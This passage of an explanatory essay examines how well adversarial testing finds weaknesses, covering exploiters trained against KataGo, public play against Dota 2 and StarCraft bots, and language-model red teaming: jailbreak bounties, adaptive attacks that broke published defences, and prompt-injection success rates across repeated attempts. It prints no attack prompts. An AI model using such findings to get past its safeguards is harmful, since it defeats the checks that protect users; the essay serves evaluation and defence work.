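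The searches also weren't independent. Each exploiter started from the previous one, so a bad strategy in one round could handicap the next. Budgets ranged from 238 to 1,195 GPU-days, and the researchers adjusted the training by hand when it went wrong. In round 4, for example, the exploiter was winning only 3% to 5% of games against a target with 64 visits, and it began to improve after they restarted it against a target with 4 visits. A less experienced tester, or one less convinced that an exploit existed, might have failed to find one more often.

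Whether an exploiter counts as a miss depends on how much the target searches. Every target in the nine rounds was easy to beat when it didn't search. At 4,096 visits, the two fresh exploiters also missed, which would make the miss rate 5 in 11 and leave the probability at 0.65. The miss rate may be even higher, because several of the nine exploiters had never trained against a target with more than 64 visits and may also have failed at 4,096.

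The rate covers only weaknesses that somebody eventually found. Every exploiter in the nine rounds used a cyclic attack, and all of them descended from an exploiter that already used one. The searches were good at finding new variations of that attack, but their record gives little idea of how often they would miss something unrelated, like the gift attack. If the final target has a kind of weakness nobody has thought of, all nine searches missed it and the rate doesn't include it.

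Tseng and colleagues started an exploiter from a copy of KataGo's own network and trained it against the 2022 KataGo, which was already known to lose to the cyclic exploit. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps. The researchers accept that it might have improved eventually, but their other exploiters had shown clear progress by that point. Starting from the strongest available player made the search worse here.

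### What the defences achieved

Each percentage in the table is the exploiter's total training compute, including that of any earlier exploiter it started from, as a share of the target's training compute. The 13% for May 2023 therefore includes both the original cyclic exploiter's training and the extra 1,155 GPU-days.

| Target agent | Earlier null result | Later exploiter | Win rate | Target's visits | Cost |
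|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | No known exploit since 2019 | Passing | 99.9% | No search | 0.13% |
| KataGo, 2022, patched | Passing exploiter won 0 of 1,000 | Cyclic | 95.7% | 4,096 | 10–14% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic exploiter won 0 of 50 | Cyclic, trained further | 47% | 4,096 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Original cyclic exploiter no longer won | Gift | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Original cyclic exploiter no longer won | Cyclic, trained further | 65% | 4,096 | 13% |
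| KataGo, May 2024 | Gift exploiter won 0 of 200 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic exploiter won 2.5% | Cyclic, trained further | 78% | 65,536 | 467% |
| Agent after nine rounds | Beat exploiters 1 to 8 | Exploiter 9 | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |

The defended agents were harder to beat than the original KataGo. The cyclic exploiter won 72% of games against the 2022 version at ten million visits, while no later exploiter won more than 56% against a defended KataGo at 65,536 visits. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more compute against the retrained network than against the old one, and thought it plausible that much more retraining could make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. Exploiter 9 used more than three times as much compute as the original cyclic exploiter and won much less often.

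Beating a fixed attack also takes much less compute than producing one. Over the nine rounds, the defence used 282 GPU-days and the attack 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues take this as a reason to think that a Go program trained against a large enough collection of attacks might become fully robust. Producing the attacks is the bottleneck, so they recommend looking for faster ways to find them.

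But the defender keeps this advantage only if the attacker stops training. An attacker can continue training an old exploiter instead of starting over, and the extra training needed to beat each new KataGo fell from 1,155 GPU-days for the May 2023 network to 1,098 for December and 293 for May 2024. KataGo's own training grew from about 26,000 to 41,500 GPU-days over the same period. The nine-round defence also made the agent somewhat weaker in ordinary play, since the original KataGo beat the final target in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

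If an agent's robustness is the least compute needed to train a successful exploiter, then the compute used in a successful attack is an upper limit on it, but a failed attack gives no lower limit. If the exploiter only has to win half its games, the compute used to train the target is also a trivial upper limit, because a copy of the target would win half.

At 4,096 visits, the nine-round agent withstood two attackers trained without access to its earlier versions, one for 1,401 GPU-days and the other for 2,434. This is some evidence that the agent is safe against attackers trained with the same method and similar compute. It is much weaker evidence of safety against someone who has exploiter 9 or finds a quicker way to train an exploiter.

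### AlphaZero copies in Go and the null result in chess

*Approximate Exploitability* reports a similar reversal within a single set of experiments. Timbers, Bard and colleagues attacked two Go agents trained by AlphaZero's method, each searching 800 positions per move. Their exploiters won roughly 20% of games against one agent and 40% against the other, both below half, so neither result proves a weakness.

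With the schedule of gradually increasing search described earlier, the win rate rose to around 90%. (Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90% against a target without search and 65% at 800 visits. Either figure turns a null result into an exploit.)

Before adding the gradual schedule, the researchers had used the 20% and 40% results to compare the two agents. The agent that lost less often to its exploiter won only 23% of its games against the other agent, which the researchers took as a sign that ordinary results can hide an agent's worst case. The general point is sound, and KataGo's history supports it. But both searches were far from finding the best response, so ranking the agents by these results could reflect which one was easier to learn against rather than which had the larger weakness.

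The same researchers exploited a chess agent that had trained for 50,000 steps, but their method failed against agents that had trained for 100,000 steps or more. They attribute the failure to a lack of learning signal. An exploiter learns by comparing games that went well with games that went badly, and if practically all of them go badly, the results don't show which moves were better.

The Go experiments make this explanation credible. Wang and colleagues started their exploiter against weak versions of KataGo because of the same problem. Their exploiter's network also learned to predict things like who would end up owning each point on the board, which helped because it could learn this even from lost games. The gift exploiter stalled when its target became too strong too quickly, and recovered when the researchers increased the target's strength more slowly.

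The exploiter could succeed at 50,000 steps and fail at 100,000 either because more training removed the agent's weaknesses or because it made the agent so strong that the exploiter couldn't begin to make progress. The 50,000-step agent works as a positive control, but it is easier to beat than the agents that mattered, so success against it doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test would train the exploiter that beat the 50,000-step agent against a series of agents, each trained slightly longer than the last. If it kept winning well past 100,000 steps, the original failure came from the search. If it still stalled, the case for robust chess agents would be somewhat stronger, though exploiters 5, 6 and 8 stalled too.

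The attacks on Go programs don't establish how likely chess programs are to have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they recommend attacking strong programs in other games to find out. The cyclic exploit depends on capturing surrounded groups, which has no counterpart in chess. A prior probability based on KataGo's history would be too high for chess if KataGo's weakness comes from something specific to Go. It would be about right if the weakness comes from self-play, as Tseng and colleagues suspect, since AlphaZero used self-play for both games.

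## Play against humans and public use

People had played against KataGo for about three years before anybody trained an exploiter against it, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the passing or cyclic weakness in that time. But one person who knew what to look for needed only a handful of games to beat a strong version of KataGo repeatedly, which suggests that the earlier games did not amount to one very long failed search.

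### One player with the right idea

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, studied the cyclic exploiter's game records and then played the attack without help from a computer. The attacker has to make the capture of the ring certain before the program detects the danger, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customized KataGo run by someone outside the research and the strongest bot then available on the online Go server KGS. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 68% to nearly 100%, so fifteen games were enough to show a weakness. Pelrine also won after giving the bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional who received nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or computer.

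The attack also worked against KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits per move, a setting where even top professionals normally can't win. Other people have since used it to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

### Why ordinary games missed it

Most people who play a strong Go program are trying to play well, but the cyclic attack is bad Go, and the exploiter that discovered it loses to amateurs. Better players are less likely to find the attack by chance because they have learned to avoid the moves it requires.

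Some made-up rates show how much this matters. Suppose the attack wins 93% of the time when somebody plays it. If ordinary players play it by chance in one game out of 100 million, the chance of seeing even one such win in a million games is less than 1%. If people looking for odd strategies play it in one game out of 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one in 5,000 games is 99%.

Wang and colleagues also tested crude strategies that no serious player would use. A KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random. The passing weakness caused these losses, since they stopped when the researchers patched it. People usually agree on which stones are dead at the end of a game and remove them, so this weakness would not decide their games. Ordinary games between people and KataGo were therefore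 a poor test for it.

Using KataGo for analysis may be an even weaker test than playing against it, because people who use it to see who is ahead usually trust its evaluation over their own. In a cyclic position, KataGo's evaluation would show its own side as almost certain to win, and the user would have little reason to doubt it.

Even if somebody had beaten KataGo by accident, they would have had to recognize the win as repeatable, try it again and tell others. KataGo's developer also kept releasing new networks, which can have different weaknesses, so three years of games were spread over many versions.

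For these reasons, the detection power of those three years was probably low. If it was 5%, someone who was 80% sure at the start that KataGo had an exploit should still have been 79% sure in 2022.

### A bot that a champion called unbeatable

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams, usually of five players, each try to destroy the other's base. In August 2017, OpenAI tested a bot that played a one-against-one version. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot won 26 of 27 games against six current and former professionals over five days. The first three professionals agreed that a player called Sumail would work out how to beat it, but he lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable.

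Six losses are little evidence, because they are compatible at the 95% level with a true win rate of up to 39%. Sumail also won two of three games against the previous day's version of the bot, but those games are not among the 27.

OpenAI then set up the bot at a public event, where players tried to beat it "by any means possible" in more than 1,000 games. They found three kinds of exploit:

- In one, the player repeatedly got the bot's creeps (the computer-controlled soldiers that each side sends out) to chase them around the map. Dozens of creeps ended up following the player, and the bot's defensive tower eventually fell.
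- Another started with two cheap items that make a character faster or its target slower, which allowed a quick first kill. The player then had to use this head start to kill the bot once more.
- The last required landing three to five spells in a short time at the very start of the game. It takes a lot of skill, but several players with ratings below Sumail's managed it.

Unlike the professionals, who were trying to win a match, the crowd was trying to break the bot. The crowd also played about forty times as many games, so the effect of its motive can't be separated from the effect of playing more games. But the first exploit is not something anyone would do in a normal match.

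OpenAI changed the bot during the week of professional matches. The bot's one loss in 27 games came against an opponent who bought an unusual item early, and OpenAI added that purchase to the bot's training. So several versions of the bot won the other 26 games. By the end of the week, the bot was winning 60% of games against the version from one day earlier, and we can learn little about a version's weaknesses from the record of an older one.

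### Four days of OpenAI Five

OpenAI's next program, OpenAI Five, played the five-against-five game and beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on April 13, 2019. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG opened with a line-up chosen to exploit the program's perceived weaknesses. The plan failed, and OG had hardly any chance to try another in two games.

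To find out how exploitable the program was, OpenAI then opened it to the public from April 18 to 21 in an event called Arena. OpenAI (2019) wrote beforehand that it had known clever strategies would beat the one-against-one bot but did not know whether they would beat OpenAI Five.

The program played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 of them, to 29 teams. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI's 2019 paper, reports a win rate of 99.4%. That figure includes as wins 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some of them as soon as both sides had chosen their characters. Without those games, the win rate was 99.0%.

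The search was less thorough than the number of games suggests. Each team played 2.3 games on average, including the ones it abandoned, so most teams had little chance to learn from a loss and try something else. Irpan (2019), writing the day after the OG match, joked in a heading that "A Million 3k MMR Teams at Five Million Keyboards Have to Win Eventually". (MMR is a player's skill rating, and 3,000 was a little above the middle in 2017.) But the wins did not come from numbers alone, as the players who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

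Players used Reddit and Discord to share weaknesses they found in the program, and one professional encouraged them by pointing out that the program was frozen: "They are not learning, but we humans are." Vice's *We Will Win* reported this during the event. It also reported that players concluded from one of the first wins that the program was bad at handling split-pushing, a tactic of attacking several parts of the map at once.

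One team won ten games in a row with a consistent version of this tactic. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the players avoided team fights, cut off the program's creeps before they reached the players' base, and used invisibility to escape and to attack buildings. The program was slow to defend the main building of its own base, so the players bought items that destroy buildings quickly. An evenly matched team would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so this team had almost certainly found a strategy that won more than half the time. The other 28 winning teams won 32 games between them.

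GamesBeat reports that nobody beat the program until game 459. At that point, the rule of three would have put an upper limit of about 0.65% on the average team's chance of winning. The final figure was 0.58%, which is within that limit. But the limit applied only to the average team, and the team that won ten games in a row was far from average.

### What OpenAI concluded

During the event, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Vice it was an open question whether top teams could learn to beat the program consistently, and whether people could find exploits that would let even low-ranked teams beat it. One team won ten times in a row, which suggests that top teams can learn to beat it consistently. Brockman said afterwards that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect bots programmed by hand.

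This conclusion is reasonable because it concerns the kind of weakness that the search was good at finding. With thousands of teams sharing notes, a simple trick that worked for everybody would probably have spread. But the result also made Brockman more confident that future AI systems could be made robust, which is a much bigger claim. OpenAI Five played with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and the event lasted four days.

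Some weaknesses came from hand-written rules rather than from training. nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team, explained on Reddit that a script decided when the program bought certain items. Brockman said that the scripted parts were a clear weakness that more training would not fix, but the program could learn to deal with invisibility. Nobody could check this in public, because OpenAI ended the competitive part of the project after the event. It is unknown how many other teams would have copied the winning strategy in a second week.

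OpenAI soon trained a second program, Rerun, which did far better against OpenAI Five than any human team. Rerun was trained from scratch with about a fifth of the compute, and it won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. That puts OpenAI Five's exploitability at 0.96 or more, close to the maximum. Rerun trained by self-play and was a stronger player, so its wins don't point to a specific blunder like KataGo's. Even so, OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate against the public did not rule out losing nearly every game to an opponent that existed within two months.

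### Opponents who did not know what they were playing

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which both players build armies and fight in real time. OpenAI wrote in April 2019 that AlphaStar, like OpenAI Five, had beaten good professionals in private but lost its live match against one. Private wins against a few invited players did not show how the next opponent would do.

Later that year, DeepMind entered AlphaStar in the ranked games that ordinary players use. DeepMind's paper *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. According to The Register (2019), the middle version played 180 games in a European league of about 90,000 players, and the final version started from the middle version's rating and played another 90 there.

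Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* reports that players ticked a box if they were willing to face the program, but PC Gamer's *How a team of AI researchers took on all comers at StarCraft 2* reports that they didn't know which games were against it. Hiding the program's identity made the ranking fairer, since nobody could change their play to suit the opponent. It also made the games nearly useless as a search for exploits, because a player who doesn't know the opponent is a program has no reason to try a strategy that would work only against a program. Even someone who noticed something odd could not ask for a rematch with the same opponent.

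Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Garisto (2019) that he thought AlphaStar still had weaknesses, including against strategies it had not seen. The ranked games could hardly have settled whether he was right. DeepMind (2019) published all the replays, which would help anyone studying the program, but a replay can't show how the program would have responded to a different move.

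| Target agent | Games | What its opponents were trying to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2019 to 2022 | Not counted | Practise, analyse or win | No known exploit |
| JBXKata005 | 15 | Use the cyclic attack | 14 losses |
| OpenAI's 2017 bot, professionals | 27 | Win a match | 1 loss |
| OpenAI's 2017 bot, public event | Over 1,000 | Beat it by any means | Three kinds of exploit |
| OpenAI Five, world champions | 2 | Win a match | No losses |
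| OpenAI Five, Arena | 7,257 | Beat it, often with shared notes | 42 losses, ten to one team |
| AlphaStar, final version | 90 | Win a ranked game | Ranked above 99.8% of players |

*Losses are the target agent's.*

### What human attackers add

The best argument for public exposure is that people trying to break a program search differently from a trained exploiter. An exploiter that never beats its target can get stuck, as may have happened in chess, but people can lose every game and still learn that the program ignores invisible characters. They can also take an idea from one program and try it on another, as Go players did with the cyclic attack. A few thousand people with different ideas are less likely to all miss the same weakness than repeated runs of one training method.

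When a program's strategy is secret, human players have roughly the same access as a real attacker, since they can only play against it and watch the results. The professionals who lost to the poker program Polaris did not find the weaknesses that an exact calculation later revealed. Their failure to find them is some evidence that such a program is safe from people with the same limited access.

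In Go, people who knew what to look for had longer to search for exploits. After Wang and colleagues published their attack, online players kept finding new arrangements of the ring, and KataGo's developer added them to its training. Tseng and colleagues report that the share of self-play games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. Human search had become much more productive, but trained exploiters still beat the networks trained on these positions, in 2023 and again in 2024.

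Human attackers are still useful, because the players weren't trying to prove that KataGo was safe, and nobody recorded how many of them looked for something other than rings. But a long period without a new human exploit is weak evidence that an agent would withstand an attacker with a few hundred GPU-days. The Arena's players had a frozen target, a clear reason to attack it and a way to share results, but only four days. A stronger test would keep the same version available for months, reward people for beating it, and record how many came back after losing, since a team that plays once and leaves has barely searched for an exploit.

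## Red teaming of language models

People attack language models, as players attacked OpenAI Five, to find out what breaks them. Most look for a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safety rules. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in some field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) argues that universal jailbreaks matter most for weapons, because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to a long series of questions to build one.

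A person or a program has to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded, as in other red teaming. Most models generate text partly at random, so an input that fails once may work on the next try. Developers often put filters around a model, so an attack may target several programs working together.

### Attacks that missed known weaknesses

By 2023, researchers had programs that search for inputs that make a language model misbehave. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) tested two of them on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic output. The better program succeeded in at most 8% of cases, compared with 84% against GPT-2, an older model without safety training. The low rate against Vicuna could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were too weak.

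To find out which, the researchers built a positive control. They fed GPT-2 up to a million short pieces of text and noted words that it produced only about once in a million inputs. For each of these words, the attack had to find an input that made GPT-2 produce it. The researchers knew such an input existed because they had already found one by brute force.

| Search method | Cases solved | Cases solved with ten times as much text to work with |
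|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| Better attack program | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| Weaker attack program | 3.1% | 9.5% |

A failed attack is very weak evidence of robustness when the detection power is 11%. Someone who was 80% sure that a model had this kind of weakness should still be 78% sure after the better program fails to find it.

The control is an imperfect match for Vicuna because Carlini and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 to limit the computation needed for brute force. They expected safety-trained models to be harder to attack, which would make detection power on Vicuna even lower. But Vicuna could have had weaknesses more common than one input in a million, which would be easier to find.

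Carlini and colleagues also attacked chatbots that accept images, some of which used Vicuna to write their replies, and every attack succeeded. This doesn't prove that a text input could have done the same, since an image gives an attacker much finer control. They conjectured that better text attacks would eventually work too.

### Twelve defences tested again

Researchers have since published many defences for language models, usually with a test in which hardly any attacks succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve of them with adaptive attacks, developed against each defence. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original tests of most of the twelve, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

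Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard benchmark but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. In the study's online competition, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks against one of these defences and 178 against the other.

The 1% figure is like a failed replay in Go, because the benchmark's attacks were a fixed list written before the defence existed.

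Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their results refute the claim that these defences are robust, but not the weaker claim that a defence keeps out attackers with limited computing power. They chose the twelve defences to cover a range of techniques, not to survey the whole field, but the results are a good reason to start with a high prior probability that the next defence has a weakness.

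Commercial models show a similar gap. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a white paper from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports attacks on two Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. Three other models judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful only if at least two of them judged it successful.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
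|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 85 of 46,956 | 21 of 46,956 |
| Strongest adaptive attack | 901 of 7,826 | 477 of 7,826 |

Each request had six fixed attacks. The fixed attacks broke at most 1.1% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.3% against Fable 5, even if every success came from a different request. The strongest adaptive attack broke 11.5% and 6.1%. A tester could have made nearly 47,000 fixed attempts on each model and missed at least nine tenths of the requests that the adaptive attack broke.

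### A private bounty and a public demonstration

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs. The company trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a private bounty programme. The 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000.

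Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

This null result concerns only large exploits, because participants did find smaller ones. Nine reports answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, and four answered the hardest. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A system that refused everything would be perfectly robust, so failing to exploit this prototype provides little evidence about a version people would want to use.

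In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a system protected by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results.

| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated hours of attack | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants who got every question answered | 0 | 4 |
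| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

No participant got past all eight questions in the first five days, so the demonstration would have been a second null result if it had ended then. Four participants succeeded in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their strategies to be universal and another to be a borderline case.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them after noticing an attack. These are good reasons to think the demonstration overstates the danger in practice. But participants in the bounty also received some feedback, and an easier search is a better test of whether a weakness exists.

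The two results may differ by chance. If attackers like these find a universal jailbreak about once every 3,700 hours, a 4,720-hour search will find none 28% of the time. By the rule of three, the bounty's failure to find one is compatible with a rate as high as one every 1,600 hours. Both calculations treat all hours as equally productive, which is doubtful because the successes in the demonstration all came near the end. Still, the bounty could not rule out a weakness that a public crowd would find within a week.

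### What later versions showed

Anthropic then ran a similar bounty on four more systems. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, and as a universal jailbreak if it does so for all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
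|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single filter that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The universal jailbreaks of the previous generation took their finders 27 hours on average, and the one for the single filter took 100 hours.

The bounty found no universal jailbreak for the two-filter system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty therefore found a universal jailbreak for two of the three systems in the table that are known to have had one. The proportion was also two-thirds in the nine rounds of attack on KataGo, but this sample is even smaller.

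The final version withstood 1,736 hours of attack. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the four, but the bounty alone is weak evidence because it included far fewer attempts on this version than on most of the others. The previous generation had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final version would find none 32% of the time. They would find at most one high-risk vulnerability 12% of the time.

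Cunningham and colleagues also tested combinations of filters on about 7,000 earlier attack transcripts, and the combination used in the final version let the fewest attacks through. This is further evidence that the design improved, but the transcripts are replays of attacks on other systems. The best available check would be to have the kind of experts who broke the two-filter system try to break the final version.

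### How success grows with the number of attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once, so the success rate for a single attempt may be a poor guide to the risk. Some developers now publish success rates for different numbers of attempts in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. The figures below concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page.

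The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives figures from the system card for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card for Opus 5. The last column extrapolates from the single-attempt rate, assuming that every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

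| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |

*The tests differ, except that Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 took the same one. The Opus 4.6 figures are without additional safeguards, which lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.*

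The attacker's success rate rises quickly with more attempts, but always more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent, probably because some cases break almost at once while others hold however often the attacker tries. About a fifth of the cases in the Opus 4.6 test survived 200 attempts. Franco found something similar for jailbreaks, where most successes came within the first one or two rounds of refinement and later rounds added little.

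If two hundred attacks on one hard case fail, the tester has strong evidence about the agent's robustness in that case but only weak evidence about other cases. A tester with a fixed number of attempts will often learn more by spreading them over many cases, though some weaknesses appear only after persistent attacks on a single case.

Results also differ between uses of the same model. According to VentureBeat, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against the graphical interface. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the true rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, and the result does not bound the rate for other kinds of task. If attacks succeeded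 at Opus 5's overall single-attempt rate of 0.2%, 129 scenarios would also produce no successes about three quarters of the time.

### When two success rates can be compared

Published comparisons sometimes mix rates that allow different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examine a study that reported 89% success for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The 89% in effect counted a request as broken if any of 392 replies was harmful, while the 31% came from one reply per request. If each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. (Even the 31% supports the conjecture of Carlini and colleagues, because it came from an automated text attack on a safety-trained model.)

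The researchers also sent plain requests, without any jailbreak, to a version of Llama 2, a safety-trained chatbot from Meta. After 50 tries at each, 83% of the requests had produced at least one reply judged harmful. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, which allowed about as many tries, the best jailbreak reached 88% on the same model and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a jailbreak that does no better than repeating a plain request adds almost nothing. Reporting only the rate for single replies makes a defence look much safer than it is against a user who keeps trying.

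Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two rates is meaningful only if the quantities they estimate are comparable and each test measures its quantity accurately. Anthropic's bounty and demonstration fail the first condition because they used different questions, feedback and standards of success.

The second condition can fail because of the judge. If the true success rate is α, the rate that a judge reports is on average

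(share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

Suppose that attacks on two systems both succeed half the time. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. A judge that misses most successes could produce a null result even when the system has a real weakness.

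The requests may also be poorly chosen. One widely used set contains ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Counting answers to such requests as successful attacks inflates the measured danger.

None of this affects red teaming that only aims to find examples, since one verified harmful answer is enough. A null result has no example to support it, so what it shows depends on the test's definition of success and the number of attempts allowed.

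### Forecasting failures from a clean test

The test suites that Kaur audited are too small to catch a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a way to estimate the risk from a smaller test, even one in which nothing goes wrong. Whether a reply was harmful is a yes-or-no result, but a developer can often calculate how likely the model was to give a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this the input's elicitation probability, and their forecast uses the most dangerous inputs in the test:

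1. Calculate the elicitation probability, p, of every test input.
2. Take the ten inputs with the highest p.
3. Fit a straight line that relates −log(−log p) to the logarithm of how rare such an input is.
4. Extend the line to the number of inputs that the model will receive in use.

Extreme value theory, which is also used to model rare floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The line would mean that each tenfold increase in the number of inputs shrinks the exponent of the worst input's probability by the same proportion.

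Suppose the worst of 100 inputs would produce a harmful reply one time in a million (10^−6), and the worst of 1,000 would do so one time in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in inputs, it will be 2.67 at 10,000 inputs, or about one time in 460, and 1.78 at 100,000 inputs, or about one time in 60. A test that sampled one reply to each of 1,000 inputs would almost certainly find no harmful replies. But someone who found the worst of 100,000 inputs and tried it 42 times would have an even chance of getting one.

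Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written inputs for each. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 inputs, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so the other forecasts must often have been far off.

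Underestimates are the worst errors for safety. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a stand-in for a useful answer.

The forecast assumes that real inputs will come from the same source as the test inputs and that attackers will not adapt. It is therefore well suited to estimating what will go wrong when millions of people send ordinary requests, or when somebody makes many more attempts of a familiar kind. An adaptive attack uses inputs from a different source. A forecast based on the fixed attacks that failed against Nasr and colleagues' twelve defences would not have covered the attacks that later succeeded.

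### Attackers weaker than their targets

A failed attack may also reflect the attacker's lack of ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 500 pairings, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, each as a fraction between 0 and 1, the capability gap is

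log[a / (1 − a)] − log[t / (1 − t)]

The capability gap between attacker and target is zero when they are equally capable and negative when the attacker is weaker. Against a fixed target, the attack success rate followed an S-shaped curve, high when the attacker was stronger and falling quickly once the target was stronger. Success rates did not exceed 20% when the gap was below −3.5. An attacker that scores 30% has a gap of about −3.5 against a target that scores 93%.

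A weak attacker's failure is therefore little evidence of how a stronger one would do. Franco's attackers were openly available models run locally, which were probably less capable than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The adaptive success rates of 11.5% and 6.1% may be well below what a stronger attacker would achieve.

Three early Llama models resisted attack much better than their exam scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social science and psychology than with their scores in science and mathematics, so the ability to persuade may matter more than general knowledge.

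The attackers in this study also used only conversational methods like those of human red teamers. In Go, the cyclic exploiter beat KataGo despite being a much weaker player, after thousands of GPU-days of training. An attacker with comparable resources might do much better against a strong language model than the curve predicts.

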